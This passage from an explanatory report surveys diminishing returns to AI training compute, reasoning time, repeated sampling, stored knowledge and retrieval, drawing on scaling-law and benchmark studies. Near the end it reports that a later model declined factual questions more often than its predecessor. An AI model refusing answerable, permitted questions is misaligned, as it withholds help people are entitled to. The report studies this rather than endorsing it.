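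*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the disagreement to two choices in the 2020 study. Kaplan's team left some parameters out of the count and used small models, in which those parameters make up a large share of the total. Simulating the same choices with Hoffmann's formula roughly reproduces Kaplan's result.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), the source of Epoch AI's estimates, reconstructed the data from Hoffmann's published graphs and found that the formula, with its printed constants, didn't fit them. The margins of error on the constants were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding added another error. The corrected constants agree with the advice to increase model size and training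 text together.

Even a careful fit to training results can leave the compute needed for further progress very uncertain. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training results and looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. It then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that difference arises because the standard procedure fails to find the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. The evidence for diminishing returns in loss is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular estimate of the compute needed for further progress.

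Predicting scores on useful tasks adds another uncertain step. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, once projected that raising the training budget of a model that writes computer programs from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of correct programs from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would bring it to 80%, and a trillion to 90%. CSET added that the record already exceeded those numbers, because users had found better ways of applying existing models. The projection had not allowed for such improvements, which turned out to matter more than the budget.

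### Training on the same text again

The formula assumes that every training token is new. Once developers run out of new text, they can train on the old text again, and Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained about 400 models with different amounts of repetition and fitted the results with

effective text = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))],

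where *U* is the amount of distinct text, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *R\** is a constant of about 15. Four passes over the text are worth about 3.7 passes' worth of new text, so the loss from repetition is hardly noticeable. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.6, and forty are worth about 15. No number of passes is worth more than about 16.

This is a plateau in the strict sense. New text would still improve the model, and a training method that gets more out of each pass might too. The result gives some support to the argument that models which have absorbed most human writing will gain less from further training on it, but it also shows that a developer can multiply the useful supply of text several times before that happens.

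### Reinforcement learning

Developers can also continue training without new text by using *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The model trains on its own attempts, so a problem can be useful more than once.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study the returns. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them regularly on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted the share of correct answers with an S-curve:

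R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B].

*R₀* is the starting score, *C* is the compute used so far and *A* is the level at which the fitted curve flattens. *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* determines how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, the model has made two-thirds of the gain at twice *C_mid*, 80% at four times and 89% at eight times.

In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. Most changes to the training method only made the model approach *A* sooner. But computing the model's last layer with more digits of precision raised *A* itself from 0.52 to 0.61, and some changes to the training objective also raised it considerably. Khatri and colleagues call *A* a performance ceiling, but it is a plateau, since changes like these can raise it. Using a larger model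 raised it too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes in its updated version that Llama 4 Scout matched and then passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

The fitted value of *A* is also somewhat uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an S-curve and a simple logarithmic curve both fit such training runs almost perfectly, because the flattening usually appears only in a late stage that most runs never reach. The two curves still lead to very different long-run predictions, since the logarithmic one has no upper limit. Khatri's team correctly predicted the result of one further doubling, but that can't establish where the curve levels off. Laskos had the same difficulty when he estimated the rating of perfect chess from the gains of one program.

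### Ways to spend thinking time

Once a model is trained, a user can still improve its answers by using more computation on each question. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so the simplest way is to let it write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step can build on the previous ones, which makes this a form of serial thinking. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues lengthened a model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two of the 30 questions.

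Another way is to ask the same question many times and keep a correct answer if there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a chance *p* of 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) on a set of real software faults, using automatic tests to check each repair. Their model solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%, so a weaker model with many attempts beat a stronger one with a single attempt.

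The gains in such experiments are often close to logarithmic, and the mix of easy and hard problems can explain why. Suppose a test has 100 problems, of which ten need one or two attempts, ten more need up to four, another ten need up to eight, and so on. Each time the number of attempts doubles, the model solves ten more problems, until none are left. The same model would produce a different curve on a test with a different mix.

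A user can also combine the two methods by searching. The model proposes several next steps, a checker scores them, and the search continues from the best. In experiments by Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), choosing the method according to the difficulty of the question matched the accuracy of simple repeated sampling while using about a quarter of the computation. But on easy questions, a long search could lower accuracy because it found steps that the checker wrongly scored highly.

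### When the checker makes mistakes

Repeated sampling only helps if someone can recognise the correct answer among the others. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is correct is

p / [p + (1 − p) · f].

If the model is right 1% of the time and the checker passes 1% of wrong answers, about 50% of the accepted answers are correct. A million more attempts wouldn't change that share, because correct answers and wrongly accepted ones would increase in the same proportion. Reducing the checker's error to 0.1% would raise the share to 91%. A better model that is right 20% of the time would reach 96% even with the original checker.

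Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) and tested it on programming exercises whose automatic tests let some faulty programs through. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the tests but were wrong, so even with unlimited attempts they could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model.

When a checker ranks answers, accuracy can fall, not just level off, as the number of answers grows. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to grade solutions to school mathematics problems and picked the solution with the highest grade. Accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that the model graded highly.

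A user who has no way to check answers can sample the model many times and take the most common answer. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy with both voting and trained graders stopped improving after a few hundred samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising up to 10,000 samples.

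### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse when no checker is involved. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues collected examples in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In one group of tasks, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities about their varieties, and has to say how many fruits there are. Several models got this wrong more often when they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the probabilities.

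In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. They relied on hours of study when they reasoned briefly, but with more reasoning some shifted towards plausible, less informative facts, such as sleep and stress. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this. Accuracy on some long logic puzzles also fell with more reasoning.

These tasks were designed to expose the problem, so they don't measure how common it is in ordinary use. But they show that a real model differs from the ideal agent of decision theory, which can always ignore a useless thought. A model's earlier reasoning becomes part of its later input, and the model may be unable to disregard a bad idea in it. A rule for when such a model should stop reasoning has to account for damage to the answer as well as the compute that more reasoning uses.

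### Why small gains per step can matter

Most of the scores so far are for single questions, but small improvements in accuracy matter much more on long jobs, like the hundred-step job in the first section. If errors are again independent and any one of them ruins the job, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of job that the model completes half the time:

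n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

For small error rates, the task length *n* is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relation to argue that tests made of short questions understate progress. If an AI system's value depends on how long a job it can finish, the last fraction of a percent of accuracy may be worth more than all the earlier gains.

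Training compute still has diminishing returns when performance is measured by the length of task a model can finish. Suppose ten times as much compute halves the error per step. Raising the number of steps a model can finish half the time from 69 to 138 then takes 9 additional units of compute, and going from 138 to about 277 takes another 90. This is better than logarithmic growth, which would add only 69 steps with each tenfold increase, but each unit of compute still adds less than the one before. If some errors are irreducible, the length also has a ceiling. For example, a model that can never get below one error per thousand steps can't finish more than 693 steps half the time, unless it can repair its mistakes.

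### Testing the argument about long tasks

Sinha and colleagues built a task with the simplest possible steps. The model receives a list that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to make a plan, so any failure must come from carrying out the instructions incorrectly.

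All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of the first group, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, was giving the correct total less than half the time. If its accuracy had been the same at every step, this would imply about 95% per step, well below its accuracy at the start. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, with no clear sign of diminishing gains, though the test included at most four sizes of any one model.

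Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption that steps are independent. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. The model did better at turn 100 when they corrected its earlier answers and worse when they inserted more errors. A model that has seen its own mistakes is apparently more likely to make others, perhaps because it learned in training to continue a text in the same manner. Larger models were less affected by the length of the record, but not by the errors in it. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't have this problem with errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

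Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176 in at least 80% of trials, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If steps were independent, the first two results would imply accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step. Both would round to 100% on an ordinary short test, even though GPT-5 could finish a task five times as long.

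On real tasks, the feasible length is shorter than the formula gives if errors lead to more errors, and longer if the agent can correct them. An agent that catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes can work about ten times as long. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a job has 500 routine steps and one that the model gets right 40% of the time, perfect accuracy on the routine steps can't raise the success rate above 40%. Average accuracy is also misleading if a model is reliable on some jobs and poor on others. If it gets 99.9% of steps right on half of the jobs and 97% on the rest, the formula gives a length of 44 steps for the average of 98.45%, but the model would finish half of all jobs at a length of about 83 steps.

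Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their results support the claim that small differences in reliability can matter enormously, but they don't justify using a model's score on short questions to estimate how long a software project it could complete.

### Larger token budgets

For long tasks, people now use *agents*, which are models that run programs, read the results and try again. Testers usually measure an agent's thinking time in tokens and have to set a limit on it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far higher limits than usual on five benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the average gain per doubling of the token limit.

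| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
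| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro seem to improve little with a larger budget, though the limit on TerminalBench rose by only a third and all six models were still improving when they reached it. On HealthBench, all six had stopped improving within the usual limit, at scores well below the maximum. McFadyen and colleagues can't say whether the models lacked medical knowledge, the automatic grader missed improvements, or the setup didn't suit the task. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

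The scores also count a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, so they include the benefit of a perfect checker. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. An engineer can get such feedback by running a program's tests, but someone with a question nobody can answer yet can't, and would also have to decide which of the model's answers to believe.

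The same runs can be used to compare one long attempt with ten short ones under the same total token limit. Ten short attempts did much better on HealthBench (78% against 50%) and Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%), again counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro the difference was under 3 points, and short attempts caught up only at limits of many millions of tokens, because each attempt needed enough tokens to make progress. Long attempts did poorly partly because models got stuck before they ran out of tokens. On most of the benchmarks, more than nine in ten unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Newer models gained less from starting over, and some did better on FrontierMath with a single long run.

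### Larger budgets and newer models

A higher score in a later year can come from a better model, a larger token budget or both. AISI's tests of hacking ability separate the two, and better models made the larger difference. On a simulated company network with 32 steps between the attacker and the goal, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with roughly equal gains per doubling and no sign of a plateau. With the limit fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed rose nearly sixfold in eighteen months, from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

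The two kinds of gain also reinforce each other. In another set of AISI's hacking tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only at budgets above the usual ones. AISI reports that newer models kept improving at high budgets where older ones gained little. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of six benchmarks.

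A test's token budget can change how fast models appear to improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. This was about 2 hours with the old limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

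Yet AISI has a reason to keep a low limit for some purposes. AISI explains that without it, models succeed so often that nobody can calculate the length of task at which they begin to fail, because the test tasks aren't long enough. When scores approach 100%, a benchmark can no longer show whether the next model is slightly better or ten times more reliable. Lowering the limit brings scores back into a measurable range, but the benchmark then measures what models can do under that lower limit.

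### Open problems in mathematics

One way to avoid a saturated test is to use questions nobody has answered. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the checking is about as reliable as it can be.

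Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models, including OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Since all had the same budget, this difference is a gain between models. (An error in Astra's price had let it spend more than $300, so Adamczewski and Bloom counted only the solutions that came in under the limit. Astra's budget display was also wrong, which may have affected how it paced itself.)

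The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. It solved three more problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The original run had cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, so eleven times the money bought two and a half times as many solutions. This comparison overstates how fast returns fall, because some of the money went on solving the same problems again. But Astra also made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, all of which failed. A few more attempts of the same kind would probably have added little for most of those problems.

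Formalizing a proof takes extra work, so the results are a poor guide to mathematical ability alone. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof of another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. An agent with $300 might find an argument but run out of money before it finishes writing it in Lean.

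Some of the problems that Astra failed to solve were solvable. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch gives no costs for those outside solutions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from a larger budget. The solutions do show that Astra's total of five was a plateau that lasted less than two months.

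## Experiments with language models: tasks that need much knowledge and tasks that need little

A language model with enough thinking time could in principle find a proof of an Erdős problem without learning anything new, because the proof follows from the axioms of mathematics. It could not work out a stranger's date of birth this way, however long it thought. Decades before language models could attempt either task, two AI researchers argued that most difficult tasks depend on specific facts and rules that someone has to give the program.

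### The thresholds of knowledge

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of what it knows about that task. They called this the Knowledge Principle. They accepted that search can partly replace knowledge, as it does in chess, but argued that a faster computer only divides the time a search takes by a constant, while a good rule can remove most of the search.

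Their main example was Dendral, a Stanford program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. The table shows how the number of structures Dendral had to consider for a compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N changed as its programmers added chemical knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Structures left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | |
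| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 3-fold |
| Rules for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 11-fold |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2-fold |
| Rules for NMR data | 1 | 1,000,000-fold |

NMR (nuclear magnetic resonance) measures how the atoms of a molecule respond to a magnetic field. A faster computer could have listed the million remaining structures sooner, but it couldn't have identified the right one without these measurements. The returns also didn't fall steadily, since the fourth piece of knowledge eliminated almost none of the remaining structures and the fifth eliminated nearly all of them. Adding the same five pieces in a different order would have produced different reductions.

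Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a more regular pattern over hundreds of rules. Below a "well-formedness threshold", a program has too little knowledge even to state the problem. From there up to the "competence threshold", the level of an ordinary practitioner, each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last. After that, most new knowledge concerns rare cases, so returns fall. Beyond the "total expert threshold", the program can handle almost all the rare cases too, and further knowledge of the field helps even less.

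This is an S-curve with knowledge on the horizontal axis. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough to reach competence in many practical tasks, and that the same number again would take a program much of the way to the expert threshold. They sketched the curve from their experience of building such programs, without measurements.

The curve applies to one field at a time. An expert system failed abruptly outside its field. They wrote that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. They thought a program would need broad common sense to avoid such mistakes, and that once it had enough, it could learn much faster by reading.

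### What became of Cyc

Lenat began building this stock in 1984, in a project called Cyc. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author assumed the reader already knew. The 1987 paper forecast that the work would take about a decade, 200 person-years and $50 million, and that fewer than a million entries would be enough to improve performance significantly.

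By 2017, Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and assertions, which had taken well over 1,000 person-years to write. The forecast counted larger units, so the two sizes aren't directly comparable. Businesses and government agencies used Cyc for specialised jobs, but reading never replaced hand-written entries as its main source of knowledge.

By then, language models had acquired broad knowledge by training on text. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected learning to be ineffective until people had written a large knowledge base by hand. Cyc therefore counts against their plan for acquiring knowledge, but much less against the Knowledge Principle, which researchers can now test on models that store different amounts of knowledge.

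### Why thinking cannot supply a missing fact

A model can answer "What is 4,817 × 3,906?" by calculation alone, because the question determines the answer. But "On what day of the year was this stranger born?" has 365 possible answers, and if nothing in the training text bears on the date, no reasoner can do better than guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, express this as a limit on accuracy. Thinking only processes what a finished model already contains, and processing can't create information about the outside world. If a question has *m* equally likely answers, and the model contains *I* bits of information about the right one, then

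accuracy ≤ (I + 1) / log₂(m).

Accuracy can't exceed 15% with a million possible answers and two stored bits, whether the model writes a hundred tokens or a million. The formula treats facts as independent, which is the worst case. Real facts often give clues to others. For example, someone who finished university in 1990 was probably born in the late 1960s. The formula doesn't limit accuracy in mathematics, where the answer follows from the question.

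### How much a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. If a university's founding year could be any of 500 years, storing it takes about 9 bits, or roughly 5 parameters, not counting the space needed to identify the university.

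Other methods give different estimates of capacity per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 from a similar test on small networks. But all three studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so returns to model size, measured in stored bits, are roughly constant.

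A model with enough room for a fact may still fail to store it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested Google's Gemma 3 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, failed to store 23% of them, although at 2 bits per parameter it had several times the necessary capacity. Some of that capacity has to hold grammar and skills. A model may also need to see a fact many times to store it, and a rare fact may appear only once or twice in the training text. In some cases, more passes over the right text would help more than a larger model.

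### The long tail of rare facts

Constant returns in stored bits can become diminishing returns in correct answers, because people ask about some facts far more often than others. Suppose there are a billion facts, and people ask about the most popular one twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on. A model that stores the million most popular facts can answer 68% of questions. Storing 10 million raises this to 78%, 100 million to 89%, and all one billion to 100%. Each tenfold increase in storage adds about 11 percentage points, so the share of questions the model can answer grows logarithmically with the number of facts it stores.

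Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar pattern in 93 models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Li asked them about 1,311 facts at seven levels of obscurity, from common knowledge to the specialties of little-known computer scientists. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the average score.

The line is straight partly because of how the test was designed. Li placed each question in a level according to which of six reference models could answer it, and the reference models of known size were spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale. Within the separate levels, a tenfold increase in size added 7 points on the best-known facts (where even small models did well), 30 on the fourth level and 2 on the most obscure facts. Each level seems to follow its own S-curve, so scores on a test of common facts would level off while scores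 on a test of rarer facts were still rising rapidly.

Li also asked whether newer models store more facts in the same number of parameters. On general tests, a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023. If factual knowledge had improved at the usual rate for such tests, factual scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out rapid improvement but not slow improvement, because the margin of error allows a rise of 0.33 points a month, enough for a model to match one almost twice its size from a year earlier.

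Refusals complicate such comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% without thinking, and the later Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes the drop mainly to Opus 4.8 declining to answer more often, which counts as a wrong answer on the test. The later model may therefore have stored as many facts as the earlier one.

### The best model size for facts and for code

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues tested whether the best balance between model size and the amount of training text depends on the task. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute, and measured how well each predicted the correct answers in 19 sets of factual questions and programming tasks.

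With the same training compute, larger models did better on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on code. This could have been because the usual training mix was 58% factual documents and only 20% code, so the researchers trained more models at the smallest compute budget with different shares of each. More code in the mix raised the best model size for code, and more factual text raised it for facts. But the best model size for facts at a given share of factual text was still larger than the best size for code at the same share of code.

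They suggest that code is easier to compress. One rule about loops applies to many programs, while a university's founding year helps only with questions about that university. The difference also affects ordinary scaling studies, because the best model size depends on which tasks the researchers use to measure it. Changing the evaluation text shifted the estimated best size by more than 30% at the smallest budget, and by a smaller amount, though still more than 10%, at the three largest.

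### Where longer thinking helps

Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024). CoT stands for "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps. Writing out the steps added an average of 12 points on mathematics and 14 on puzzles with symbols, but less than 1 on tasks that involved neither mathematics nor logic. In the team's own tests on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response.

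Most of those results predate models trained to reason at length. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 such models on three sets of factual questions without internet access. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on one set, SimpleQA, when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing more when it doubled to 2,048.

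More thinking often changed whether a model answered a question or declined. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning on SimpleQA grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, its share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 points. For OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, the rise was 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without any new evidence, and the answer was wrong. The returns to more thinking here plateau if only correct answers are counted, but are negative if mistakes are penalized.

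### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A person may forget a name and then remember it by thinking of related things. Calderon and colleagues looked for the same effect in 13 models. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appeared and asking it to supply the fact. They tested whether the model could recall the fact by removing the passage and asking about the fact in two directions, with two wordings for each.

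The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%. Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they at first failed to recall, but only 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. This fits Zhao's limit reasonably well, since some unstored facts can be inferred from others and the storage test may have missed some facts that were stored.

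Thinking helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63% and 85% of what it had stored. Thinking added 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. The passage in the storage test may have helped models guess, so the true storage rates could be lower. Even the little-read pages cover subjects prominent enough to have a Wikipedia article. On Li's most obscure questions, the best models scored about 22–28%, and Li thinks lucky guesses account for part of that.

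Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so some of the benefit came from the extra computation. On the first set, the gain increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

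The content of the reasoning also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name, but it answered correctly after listing the first nine. The researchers gave the model related facts like these from its own reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed, and this helped more than filler of similar length. But the model can invent some of these facts. On the first set of questions, 41% of the answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26% when at least one was false. The gap is partly because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

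Gekhman's and Zhao's results are compatible because Gekhman and colleagues compared no thinking with some, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared some with more. The first thousand or so tokens of thinking can help a model recall what it has stored, and after that there is little left to recall. Li's data support this. Thinking added an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, with the largest gains on moderately rare facts and none on the most obscure. OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" models, which think for longer, mostly scored only about one point above the standard versions.

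Training can also improve recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-20b for correct answers to trivia questions. Its recall rose by 9.9 points on similar questions but by only 0.6 on SimpleQA, a deliberately difficult benchmark. The plateau in recall therefore depends partly on training, though the small gain on SimpleQA suggests that the model had not learned many of the harder facts or still could not recall them.

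### Search tools and retrieved text

A search tool removes the limit in Zhao's formula because the model can obtain information it hasn't stored. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and reduced the share of wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without one, nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 points.

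So additional thinking usefully improved the same model's results on the same questions when it had the search tool, but results plateaued without it. With the tool, the model can use the extra thinking to choose better search terms, read more documents and compare them. Knowledge and thinking time are complements here, so a test of either alone would undervalue it.

Retrieved text also has diminishing returns. Suppose the first passage from a search engine has a 40% chance of containing the answer, and the chance of being the first to contain it halves with each further passage. If every passage also lowers accuracy by 3 points by distracting the model, the fourth raises accuracy by 5 − 3 = 2 points and the fifth lowers it by half a point, so accuracy is highest with four passages.

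Nelson Liu and colleagues measured the harm from such distraction in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. When that passage was in the middle, the model sometimes did worse than with no passages. Bowen Jin and colleagues, in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024), found that accuracy first rose and then fell as they added more search results. Irrelevant passages did more harm when they closely resembled relevant ones, and good search engines often return such passages. Newer models handle long inputs better, so the point at which more text becomes harmful has probably moved.

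### Task types and the three inputs

The table compares the returns on several kinds of task, including some from earlier sections. None of the experiments varied speed alone, so most of the speed entries are inferred from the returns to thinking time.

| Task | More knowledge | More thinking time | More speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts from Wikipedia | Little left to store: the best models have 95–98% (Calderon and colleagues) | Recovers 40–65% of stored facts missed at first (Calderon and colleagues) | Helps only until recall levels off, at roughly 1,000–2,000 tokens (Zhao and colleagues; Gekhman and colleagues) |
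| Recalling very obscure facts | 2 points from ten times the parameters (Li) | No gain (Li) | Same answer sooner (Li) |
| Finding facts with a search tool | Makes further thinking useful (Zhao and colleagues) | Accuracy up from 41% to 53% (Zhao and colleagues) | Allows more searching before a deadline (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Programming | More training text helps more than a larger model, compared with factual questions (Roberts and colleagues) | 56% of faults solved with 250 attempts, 16% with one (Brown and colleagues) | Allows more attempts before a deadline (Brown and colleagues) |
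| Board games | About 500 Elo from ten times the training compute in Hex, until play is perfect (Jones) | 303 Elo from the first doubling in chess, 68 from the thirteenth (Laskos) | Becomes thinking time when there is a clock (Laskos) |
| Laboratory research | NMR data and rules cut a million candidate structures to one (Lenat and Feigenbaum) | Cannot replace a missing measurement (Lenat and Feigenbaum) | Experiments that take months limit the gain (Lenat and Feigenbaum) |

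The last entry comes from an argument, not an experiment. Lenat and Feigenbaum observed that a million people working on a cure for cancer wouldn't find one in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine which experiments to try next.

### Tasks that need both

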